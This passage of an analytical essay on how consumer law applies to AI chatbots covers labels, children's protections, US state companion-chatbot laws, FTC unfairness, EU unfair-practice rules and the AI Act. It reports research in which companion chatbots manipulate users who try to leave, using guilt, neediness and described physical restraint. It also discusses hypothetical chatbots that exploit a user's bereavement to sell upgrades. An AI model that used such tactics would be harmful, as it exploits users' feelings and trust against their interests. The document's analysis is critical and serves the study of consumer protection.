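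Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot can make it much less persuasive. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in *Machines vs. Humans*. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold about as well as experienced salespeople. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less sympathetic.

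Labels seem to be much less effective for written arguments. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

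These results are compatible. A customer who learns that a caller is a machine can hang up before hearing the offer, and phone sales depend heavily on rapport. But the quality of a written argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. People have also become far more used to AI since 2019, so the effect found in the telephone study might be smaller today.

A notice of this kind adds very little to most conversations with an assistant. Someone who asks ChatGPT about tyres already knows it is a machine. They may not know whether a tyre company has paid for the answer, and most bot-disclosure laws do not require anyone to tell them. A shop could comply fully by introducing its assistant as "Daisy, an AI", even if Daisy continued to mention the customer's father.

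### What a label is still good for

Requiring labels helps regulators even if the labels barely reduce persuasion. A disclosure rule lets the FTC start a case with a sponsorship contract and an unlabelled answer, without first surveying users about what they thought the assistant's motives were. It also gives companies a reason to keep records of which answers were sponsored. Enforcement still depends on someone finding the contract and on penalties large enough to deter companies, as the influencer figures suggest.

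Labels also help people who already want to avoid advertising. They can pay for a plan without ads, switch to another assistant or install software that hides anything marked as sponsored. These options work for an advertisement in a separate box, but software cannot easily remove three sponsored sentences from the middle of a comparison, and the comparison may be misleading without them.

Changing an assistant's instructions seems to protect people much more than adding a label does. In the book experiment, people chose sponsored books 34 percentage points less often when the assistant placed them first but described them neutrally than when it actively promoted them. The labels were associated with a difference of less than six points. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives, auditing assistants' instructions, or restricting the persuasive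 techniques that shopping assistants may use.

ChatGPT's ordinary advertisements already follow the first suggestion, provided OpenAI keeps its promise that they do not affect answers. A Sponsored Agent does not, because its purpose is to represent a business. Its users may be more wary than the readers in the experiment, who used the same assistant for all the books. Someone who clicks on a mattress company's advertisement and starts a labelled chat should know that the agent is there to sell that company's mattresses, but may be less prepared for what it says about competitors' mattresses.

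## How does the law protect children and other vulnerable people?

A "Sponsored" label helps only people who understand what a sponsor wants and can act on that knowledge. Many five-year-olds do not understand it, and a widower talking to a companion chatbot late at night may understand it but be in no state to act on it.

Advertising law protects children and other vulnerable people in two ways. It can judge a message by how the people it reaches would interpret it, rather than by how a typical adult would. Or it can restrict the marketing outright, without having to assess how anyone would interpret it.

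### Changing the reader or banning the pitch

Under its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC judges a practice that targets or mainly affects a particular group from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. A promised cure that healthy people would dismiss can therefore be deceptive in a leaflet for the terminally ill. The rule sometimes favours the advertiser, since the FTC judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

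FTC staff applied this thinking to children online in 1997. The website KidsCom had presented product information as if it were an independent appraisal, and the staff wrote a letter calling this misleading. According to ChangeLab Solutions, the letter also set out principles for other children's sites. A chatbot that presents a paid toy recommendation as its own opinion misleads a child in much the same way.

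In Europe, Article 5(3) of the UCPD requires courts to consider the average member of a vulnerable group when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour of only that group. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader must have been reasonably able to foresee the effect on it. Loneliness and grief are not on this list, but the European Commission's 2021 guidance treats the list as illustrative.

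Outright bans avoid these questions. Since 1971 US law has kept cigarette advertisements off radio and television, whether or not they are true. British advertising rules bar gambling advertisements that appeal strongly to under-18s, and the UCPD always forbids telling children directly to buy an advertised product or to pester their parents for it. A ban is much easier to enforce than a standard that requires proof of what a child understood, but it also stops harmless advertisements.

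### The FTC takes on children's television

In 1978 the FTC proposed three rules for television advertising to children. The first would have banned all advertising to audiences with a significant share of children under eight. The second would have banned advertising to children aged eight to eleven for the sugary foods that did the most damage to teeth. The third would have required companies that advertised other sugary foods to that age group to pay for balancing messages about health or nutrition.

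The reasoning behind the first proposal was that a child who does not know a commercial is trying to sell something cannot discount what it says, so even a truthful commercial takes advantage of the child. The FTC relied on its power to prohibit unfair practices, at a time when unfairness was still loosely defined. It later wrote that it had tried to ban advertising directed to children as "immoral, unscrupulous, and unethical", and called this the most prominent example of overreaching.

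*The Washington Post* wrote in an editorial, quoted by Fentonmiller, that the plan would "turn the agency into a great national nanny". Broadcasters and makers of food and toys lobbied hard against it. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly closed the agency, and then passed a law that stopped it from basing the children's rule on unfairness. Congress also asked whether the FTC should keep any power over advertising that was neither false nor deceptive, and the FTC responded with the 1980 statement that narrowed the definition of unfairness.

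In 1981 the FTC's staff recommended ending the proceeding, and the agency did so. The staff still thought that very young children could not understand what commercials were for and that this was a legitimate concern, but they could not find a workable remedy. A ban limited to programmes watched mostly by very young children would have covered almost nothing, while a wider ban would have removed advertisements from programmes with many older viewers.

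Fentonmiller blames the episode on overconfident regulators, which seems only partly fair. The evidence about young children held up reasonably well, but the unelected commissioners failed when they tried to condemn a whole category of truthful advertising under a vague standard, against industries with powerful allies. The FTC would run a similar risk if it declared all emotional selling by chatbots unfair.

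A television station sends the same commercial to a child and a grandparent, but a chatbot operator can treat them differently if it knows which is which. State legislatures, rather than the FTC, have written most of the new rules for chatbots. In August 2026, California's Senate voted 39 to 0 to give final approval to the state's latest chatbot bill.

### A bank loan and the average consumer

Behavioural researchers have long objected that the UCPD's "average consumer" is unrealistic, because even careful people make predictable mistakes. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this objection in November 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a blog post by scholars, describes the ruling as the first time the court had elaborated on the concept in light of such criticism.

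Compass Banca offered customers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. The Italian competition authority considered this aggressive, partly because customers signed for both at once and might have thought they needed the policy to get the loan. The court called the practice "framing", psychologists' term for how presentation affects a choice.

The court held that an average consumer can have biases, and that a practice can distort the behaviour of someone who is reasonably well informed. But the mere risk of a bias does not make a practice unfair, according to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment. Someone has to establish that the practice materially distorted people's behaviour in the particular situation. Offering a loan and a policy together is therefore not always aggressive.

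Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling "a cautious update". It could still matter a good deal for AI systems, because their operators can often measure effects on customers' behaviour that a bank could only guess at. Suppose a company tests two wordings of a subscription offer and finds that 4% of users accept the first and 9% the second. Its records would show that the wording changed behaviour, but a regulator would still need to show that the second wording exploited a bias, since people may also buy more because an offer is clearer.

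The court accepted that once an authority has found such a practice unfair, it may require a pause between signing for the loan and signing for the insurance, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well. The same remedy might suit chatbots. An authority could, for example, make a companion app wait a day after an emotional conversation before taking payment for an upgrade.

### Is everyone vulnerable online?

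Article 5(3) treats vulnerability as a trait of certain people. Natali Helberger, Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and colleagues, in *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021), argue that this view no longer makes sense online. Almost everyone is easy to exploit at some time, such as after a divorce or at the end of a long shift. A shop assistant who meets a customer once will rarely know about such moments. A digital business can collect information about a customer for years, control how choices appear on the screen and test which approach works on whom. It can find a person's weak moments, or create them by encouraging dependence.

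On this view, people are vulnerable online because of their relationship with the company, whatever their age or health. The researchers want the law to treat vulnerability as normal in digital markets and to put more of the burden on businesses to show their designs are fair. Their argument applies to the companion chatbot that offers an upgrade after midnight, when its user is loneliest. Article 5(3), read literally, would not protect that user if they were a healthy, sceptical 34-year-old.

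The main objection to treating every customer as vulnerable is that the standard would lose its limits. Regulators could no longer use the term to decide whom to protect first. A bookshop that recommends a thriller to a thriller reader on payday would be exploiting a weakness, and companies would have to write for the most suggestible person they could imagine. The court in the *Compass Banca* case declined to go that far. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, is reassured that a practice escapes the ban if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer".

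This reply is convincing if the legal test is only whether a person could be vulnerable, but much weaker if the test is what the company did with a weakness it knew about. The UCPD already applies the second test in part. When a court decides whether a practice is aggressive, it must consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune that it knew about and that was serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This factor might count against the operator of the midnight chatbot, but not against the bookshop.

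### What a companion learns about its user

The group standard works fairly well for a chatbot sold to a particular group. The typical customer of an app that imitates dead relatives is bereaved, so the FTC can ask how a reasonable bereaved person would understand the app's promises. It can apply the same test to a homework companion aimed at ten-year-olds or an app for people with depression.

It is harder to apply to a general companion chatbot that learns of a user's weakness during conversation. Suppose a woman of 45 has chatted with one for a month, mostly about gardening, and then mentions that her mother died on Sunday. That evening the chatbot offers her a voice plan for $15 a month and adds, "You wouldn't have to get through the nights alone." The same line would be fairly mild advertising on a billboard.

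Under deception law, what the user has told the chatbot should probably change what it may say. The reasonable consumer's circumstances now include the death she has just described. If she would reasonably take the line to mean that the voice plan eases grief, the company needs evidence that it does. It would be a poor excuse that no employee knew about her mother, because the company's system used that information to write the offer.

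The right rule is less obvious if the offer implies nothing false. Letting the system use what it learns to help the user, but not to decide when to sell her something or how to phrase the pitch, would be better than banning all use of the information. A total ban would also stop the chatbot from suggesting a bereavement group or leaving out the cheerful reminder about Mother's Day. The narrower rule would cover the voice plan without treating a grieving or depressed adult as incapable of choosing a lawnmower.

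If such a rule applied only when an operator knew of a user's weakness, operators would have a reason not to find out. If it required them to find out, they would have to search everyone's conversations for signs of illness or loneliness, which would give them a list of the people who are easiest to exploit. They would also wrongly flag some users, such as a novelist writing a sad scene.

A single offer is also easier to judge than a slow change in a person's state. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about therapy chatbots that make a person worse over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The EU's AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Krook doubts that the act will prevent harm from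 long, manipulative conversations. The act's categories may also not cover a newly bereaved woman with a good job.

### The new state laws

American states have moved faster than the FTC. By July 2026, twelve had passed some kind of law on consumer chatbots, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These are the ones that matter most for persuasion:

| Law | Takes effect | Main protections |
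|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | 7 May 2025 | All users: limits on advertising and on selling data |
| New York, first companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users: notice that the companion is not human, and a plan for responding to suicidal users |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users: similar notice and plan. Known minors: break reminders and limits on sexual material |
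| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Minors: limits on techniques that prolong use |
| New York, second companion law | 1 January 2027 | Minors: twelve banned features |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Minors: limits on advertising, flattery, memory and time |

Utah's law comes closest to a rule on how a system may use what it learns about a person. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to label any advertisement and disclose any sponsor. The company may not use what a person tells the chatbot to choose which product to advertise or to customise how the advertisement appears. It also may not use this information to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. This is a large exception, because if a patient said they were lonely,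 the company could apparently use that to decide to advertise its premium plan that night, as long as it did not adapt the pitch. The maximum fine is $2,500 for each violation.

SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) relies mostly on notices. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have and publish a plan for responding to talk of suicide. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law does not restrict how chatbots sell to users or flatter them.

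California went much further in September 2026 with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) explains that operators that let children use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from praising children excessively, discouraging breaks or claiming a special understanding of them. The chatbots may not ask for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". By default, children can use companion chatbots for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

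SB 1119 sensibly bars an operator from using personal information from a child's chat to target advertisements, but allows it to respond to an interest in products that the child expresses during the session. An operator may therefore show a girl who asks about football boots a labelled advertisement for them, but if she says she feels ugly, it may not use that to advertise make-up to her.

California may have weaker rules for children in the first half of 2027 than it has now. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors without specifying a delay, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacements start six months later.

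New York's first law covers only systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Its second law, signed on 28 October 2026, covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans chatbots from flattering minors, making emotional appeals to them or expressing personal opinions to them, among other things. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Customer service bots are exempt if they cannot discuss anything else. A health shop's assistant would probably lose that exemption if it could chat to a teenager about their father's death.

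New York's law counts an output as deceptive if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. Before 1983 the FTC used a similar test to protect everyone, not only children. The textbook chapter *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes a court that wanted the FTC Act to protect "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous".

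Some of New York's bans seem too broad. A chatbot may not use health or personal information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop it from exploiting a heartbreak that a child described last week, but on a literal reading it would also stop it from remembering a nut allergy when the child asks for a biscuit recipe. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety. If a 17-year-old in New York asks which of two poems the chatbot prefers, an honest attempt to answer may also be illegal. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

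Washington's law raises the same problem. It restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. Zweifel-Keegan notes that these include building romantic bonds and asking for gifts to keep a relationship going. FPF's *The Rest of the West* points out that the law does not define "excessive praise". Oregon forbids outputs that simulate emotional dependence and, like California, lets people sue for $1,000 per violation.

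All of these protections depend on knowing who is a child. SB 243 protects only minors whom the operator knows about, which gives operators a reason not to ask users' ages. Oregon's law also applies when the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor. SB 1119 requires operators to either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. In New York, an operator must check ages before offering anyone the features banned for minors, and it cannot simply accept a user's word, so adults who want a flattering companion will have to prove their age.

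Courts may weaken some of these laws. In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice sued to block an earlier New York law on children's social media feeds, arguing that it violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The second companion law uses that law's methods of checking age, but has its own fallback if those rules are not in force. A ban on expressing opinions to teenagers seems more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than a ban on asking them for money.

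These laws do very little for the woman whose mother died. If she were 15 and lived in California, from July 2027 the operator could not use her mother's death to target advertising at her, and by default the chatbot would not bring the death into later conversations. If she is 45 and lives in California or New York, the state's companion law entitles her to a notice where the rules require one and to a referral for help if she mentions suicide, but it does not stop the chatbot from offering her the voice plan that same evening.

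## What can the law do when manipulation involves no false statement?

Offering a voice plan to the woman whose mother has just died is at least an attempt to sell her something. A companion chatbot can also manipulate a user's feelings just to keep them talking, without selling anything or saying anything clearly false. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this when it is easiest to see, as a user tries to leave.

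### Saying goodbye to a companion

The researchers tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, the chatbots responded to 37.4% of these farewells with an emotional appeal, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so the share across all 1,200 farewells was about 31%.

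The most common appeal suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others were needy ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), demanded an answer or hinted at something withheld. About 13% suggested that the user could not leave without the chatbot's permission, for example by describing the chatbot grabbing the user's arm. A regulator might call "I need you" a false statement, though probably few adults take it literally. A hint at something withheld is harder to call false, because a chatbot that says it wants "to say one more thing" may then say it.

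To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion app for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
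|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something withheld | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every kind of appeal. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to go. More than 40% of participants replied politely, as they might to a clingy friend.

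The effects are small in absolute terms. The most effective reply, the hint, kept people for about 82 extra seconds in one session with a chatbot they had just met. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it does not seem to depend on attachment, but the experiments did not test people who had long confided in the chatbot. More worryingly, the hint did not make people any keener to quit the app, so companies that use it may lose few customers.

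### Is a guilt-inducing goodbye unfair?

A US regulator would probably start with unfairness, which does not depend on anyone being misled. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. It may use public policy as supporting evidence, but not as its main reason for calling a practice unfair.

Lost time is the easiest injury to measure. The FTC's 1980 statement excludes trivial harm, but the FTC added in a footnote that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If an app received a million farewells a day and delayed each user by 82 seconds, its users would lose nearly 23,000 hours daily. In 2010 a federal appeals court gave some weight to lost time in a case about a website that let fraudsters create cheques on strangers' bank accounts, because even victims who recovered their money had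 spent time and trouble getting it back. But those victims had lost money first, and a court would have to go considerably further to hold that a few minutes of unwanted conversation are a substantial injury.

Distress is a weaker basis because emotional harm does not ordinarily count. The 1980 statement allows a possible exception in extreme cases where someone can show a tangible injury, and it refers to the law against harassing debt collection. One sad reply from an AI companion would not come close to that, though pleading messages sent all night might.

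Dependence seems the most promising, provided the FTC can connect it to an injury the statement already recognises. A user who spends $300 a month on a companion because they cannot bear to disappoint it has lost money, and one who regularly stays up until 4 a.m. talking to it may damage their health. The farewell study followed people for only minutes, so it cannot establish either harm.

The requirement that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury is also hard to meet. In a 1988 case about the pest control company Orkin, an appeals court said that consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to avoid it. Participants in the experiment had a prominent button for ending the conversation. After a few such goodbyes, a user also knows what to expect and can close the app without saying anything.

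The FTC's best reply comes from its 1980 statement, which says its unfairness authority is meant to stop sellers from creating or exploiting "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking". The argument that guilt can be such an obstacle is weak for a casual user, but much stronger for someone who, according to the records, tried to leave eight times in one evening and stayed each time.

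The last part of the test favours the FTC. Companion chatbots may relieve loneliness, but the agency would weigh the benefits of the appeal at the end of a conversation, not those of the whole app. Flourish offered companionship without such appeals, and the experiments found no sign that the appeals increased enjoyment. Any profit the company makes from longer sessions is not a benefit to consumers or competition.

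If a chatbot on a free app pleads once with a user who says goodbye to stay, that is probably not unfair under US law. The case for unfairness would be much stronger if the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell the user and then charged $5 to reveal it.

### Epic Games and Amazon Prime

The FTC has used its unfairness authority against dark patterns, designs that lead users into choices they did not intend or would not otherwise make. The largest of these cases have mostly concerned unwanted charges.

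In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two cases. The first was based on unfairness, and Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds to settle it. According to the FTC, the game's confusing buttons meant that players could be charged after a single press, even when they were only trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

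The other $275 million was a penalty under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for collecting children's data without their parents' consent. That second complaint also alleged that Epic acted unfairly by leaving voice and text chat on by default, which exposed children and teenagers to strangers who bullied them, harassed them or discussed suicide. This claim is a closer precedent for companion chatbots than the refund case, because the alleged injury was largely psychological. It is not a strong precedent, because Epic settled and no court decided whether such an injury was enough to make the practice unfair.

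In September 2025, Amazon agreed to a larger settlement of $2.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for refunds and a $1 billion civil penalty. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, and Amazon employees called the process "Iliad".

Only one of the FTC's claims against Amazon, about charging people without consent, relied on unfairness. The others relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. Shortly before trial, the judge held that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime.

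ROSCA mattered a great deal to the size of the settlement. The FTC can't obtain a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5 alone, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 it has had no quick way to get refunds through the courts in ordinary Section 5 cases. Under ROSCA, it can get both. If a companion app made paying subscribers talk to a pleading chatbot before they could cancel, the FTC could argue that the process was not simple. The statute would not help someone who wanted to end a free conversation.

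The Amazon settlement limited appeals to guilt in a small way. Amazon may no longer make people decline Prime by pressing a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

### Aggressive practices in Europe

European law comes closer to covering the goodbye because it does not require a substantial injury. Under Article 8 of the UCPD, the pressure need only significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and be likely to lead them to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

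Undue influence requires a position of power and some pressure. A company that runs a companion chatbot has some power over a user who is attached to the chatbot, since the company controls what it says and whether it continues to exist. The EU's Court of Justice set a fairly demanding standard for pressure in a 2019 case about a Polish phone company whose couriers waited while customers signed their contracts. The court described undue influence as "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will" and held that a courier who merely waits is not exerting it. A courier who warns that any delay will mean worse terms might be exerting it. A chatbot's "You're leaving already?" seems closer to waiting, but repeated pleas that it will suffer alone look more like pressure.

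Under Article 9, a court should consider a practice's timing and persistence, so it matters if an appeal appears exactly when someone tries to leave. The court should also consider threatening language and burdensome obstacles to ending a contract or changing supplier. A misfortune the trader knows about counts too, so the same plea could be lawful for most users but aggressive towards a user who has told the chatbot about a bereavement.

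The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes two that resemble manipulation by chatbots. A trader may not tell consumers that its job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy, and a salesman may not ignore a request to leave someone's home. A chatbot that claims it will cease to exist without its user makes much the same appeal as the trader. But the first ban applies only to a refusal to buy and the second only to a home visit, so neither fits a free conversation on a phone.

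A company could also argue that staying to chat is not a transactional decision. The European Commission said in its 2021 guidance that continuing to use a service can be one, which makes sense when the service earns money from attention. A regulator would find it harder to show that the appeal significantly impairs an average person's choice. Most people in the experiment left within two minutes, so the regulator would have a better chance with evidence about people who faced these appeals every night.

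### The AI Act's prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the thresholds for prohibition are high.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because all of these conditions must be met, a manipulative plea is not necessarily illegal.

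In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission borrows the idea of material distortion from the UCPD. The influence must be substantial enough to undermine a person's free choice, so a minor nudge does not qualify. The Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly enough to include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training, even if no person intended this. That matters for companion apps, since a model trained on romantic fiction and rewarded for long conversations could well learn to respond with a tearful goodbye when a user tries to leave.

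Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, an authority considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the effects accumulate. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour. Losing 82 seconds falls far short of significant harm, but months of deepening isolation might qualify if an authority could connect it to the app's behaviour.

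The act's separate ban on exploiting weaknesses, in Article 5(1)(b), has the same two thresholds. According to the guidelines, loneliness generally does not count as one of the social or economic situations the ban covers, because anyone can experience it. Exploiting a lonely adult would therefore usually be illegal only if it met the test in Article 5(1)(a). Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the act's drafters did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind.

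### Taking advantage of someone's trust

The ban on "abusive" practices in US consumer finance law might suit AI assistants better than any of these standards. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced it alongside bans on unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on a company to act in those interests.

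The last of these requires neither a false statement nor a substantial injury. Suppose a budgeting app's assistant has helped a user cut spending for a year. The user asks how to pay for a car repair, and the assistant warmly recommends the most expensive of three suitable loans because that lender pays the app a commission. It gives the correct interest rate. A regulator would have to show that the user reasonably relied on the assistant to look after their interests and that the app took unreasonable advantage of that reliance. Both seem likely after a year of friendly help.

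The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the ban federally, took a similar view in 2024 when it warned that comparison websites could break the law by steering people towards financial products that earned the websites more money. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with dozens of other documents, but the statute has not changed.

The companion's goodbye is outside this law because a chat is not a financial product. A New York law signed in December 2025 goes further and lets the state's attorney general pursue abusive practices by businesses in general. If a test of this kind applied to companions, the main question would be whether users reasonably rely on the company to act in their interests. Replika advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares", which would make it harder for the company to argue that users shouldn't expect this. Courts would still have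 a lot to decide about what counts as "unreasonable", because keeping someone in a chat for another minute is very different from selling them the wrong loan.

### Would this ban ordinary advertising?

Almost all good advertising appeals to emotion. Charities use guilt, insurers use fear, and perfume advertisements use longing. Dickinson's worry that bans would also cover truthful but unusually persuasive offers is therefore more serious for emotional appeals than for countdown timers. For example, the hint that kept people longest in the experiment is also a standard device in television. If "before you go, I want to say one more thing" is illegal, it is not obvious why "coming up after the break" should be legal.

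One reply is that people who see a perfume advertisement know its purpose, whereas the user of a companion app may take a plea to stay as part of a friendship. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. That makes a hidden commercial aim plausible, but the farewell study does not prove one. The appeals appeared after only four exchanges, which the researchers take as evidence that they are the apps' default behaviour. On three of the apps, however, the researchers chose from popular characters. Some of those may have been possessive by design, and users who choose such a character may want it to protest when they leave.

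A company could also escape a rule about hidden aims simply by disclosing them.

A second distinction is whether the persuasion is targeted. A charity shows everyone the same photograph, but a chatbot can make its plea only to the users who find it hardest to refuse. A rule based on this distinction would exempt most ordinary advertising and cover the midnight upgrade. It would miss much of what the study found, because the replies in the experiment worked even though everyone in each group received the same ones.

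The best place to draw a line is probably at making it hard to leave. People can simply walk past a poster, but a chatbot can respond when they try to go. A rule could let a companion answer an adult who has clearly said goodbye, but forbid it from trying to delay them. A regulator could test for this from outside, as the researchers did, without deciding what counts as manipulation in general. The rule would need an exception for users whose goodbye suggests that they may harm themselves, because the chatbot ought to keep talking to them. It could also let people opt into a companion like the vampire. But it would do nothing about emotional pressure in the middle of a conversation, such as the offer of a voice plan to the bereaved woman.

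### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

Companies would have 12 months to comply with the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act after it came into force. The proposal is at an early stage, and any of its details could change. The German government had already objected in October and would prefer to amend the existing directives, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft.

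The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the rules on aggressive practices. Sibony and colleagues report that it would also expressly count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which would settle the argument about free conversations. The Act would add to the list of vulnerabilities a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement, which would cover the bereaved woman far more clearly than the present wording does.

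Article 10 would ban any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that the UCPD covers. The new ban does not require significant harm, so it would be much easier to use than the AI Act against a companion chatbot that pleads with users. The company might reply that a sentence written by a model is not part of the interface. That argument seems weak for a chatbot, where the conversation is most of the interface, but Article 10 would be better if it explicitly covered model output.

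The proposal also blacklists ten dark patterns, and the European Commission could add more without new legislation. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten from the leaked draft. They include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, constantly pressing people to change a decision, and sending false notifications that someone has contacted them. An AI companion that pleaded after every goodbye might fall under the second of these. The campaign group EDRi (2026) had asked for a broader ban on emotionally manipulative framing that pressures people or distorts their decisions, but none of the ten is that broad.

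Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another on child safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), companies would have to let adults switch off features that the companies designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. In the leaked draft, these features included AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people interacting.

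The child safety proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, is stricter. Roeingh explains that it would require companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Companies would have to prevent such dependencies in children but could leave adults to find the setting themselves.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, expects the off switch to end up like cookie banners, with confusing controls that annoy people and protect few of them. The European Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt businesses. Among consultation respondents who supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted these features to be opt-in. The Commission also estimates that the whole package would prevent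 €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of people's lost time. Since it counts lost time as a harm, it could reasonably have asked companies to do more to prevent it.

The option favoured in the impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, however, the published version covers only advertising that targets known minors or uses sensitive categories of data, such as health information. A recent bereavement is not obviously in those categories, so a company that used it to time an advertisement would probably fall under the broader rules on manipulation.

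An off switch may work for autoplay, which many people find irritating and would disable, but it is less suited to AI companions. Many users choose a companion because it simulates a relationship, and those who have become dependent on it are probably the least likely to turn that simulation off.

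## What have regulators done about AI companies so far?

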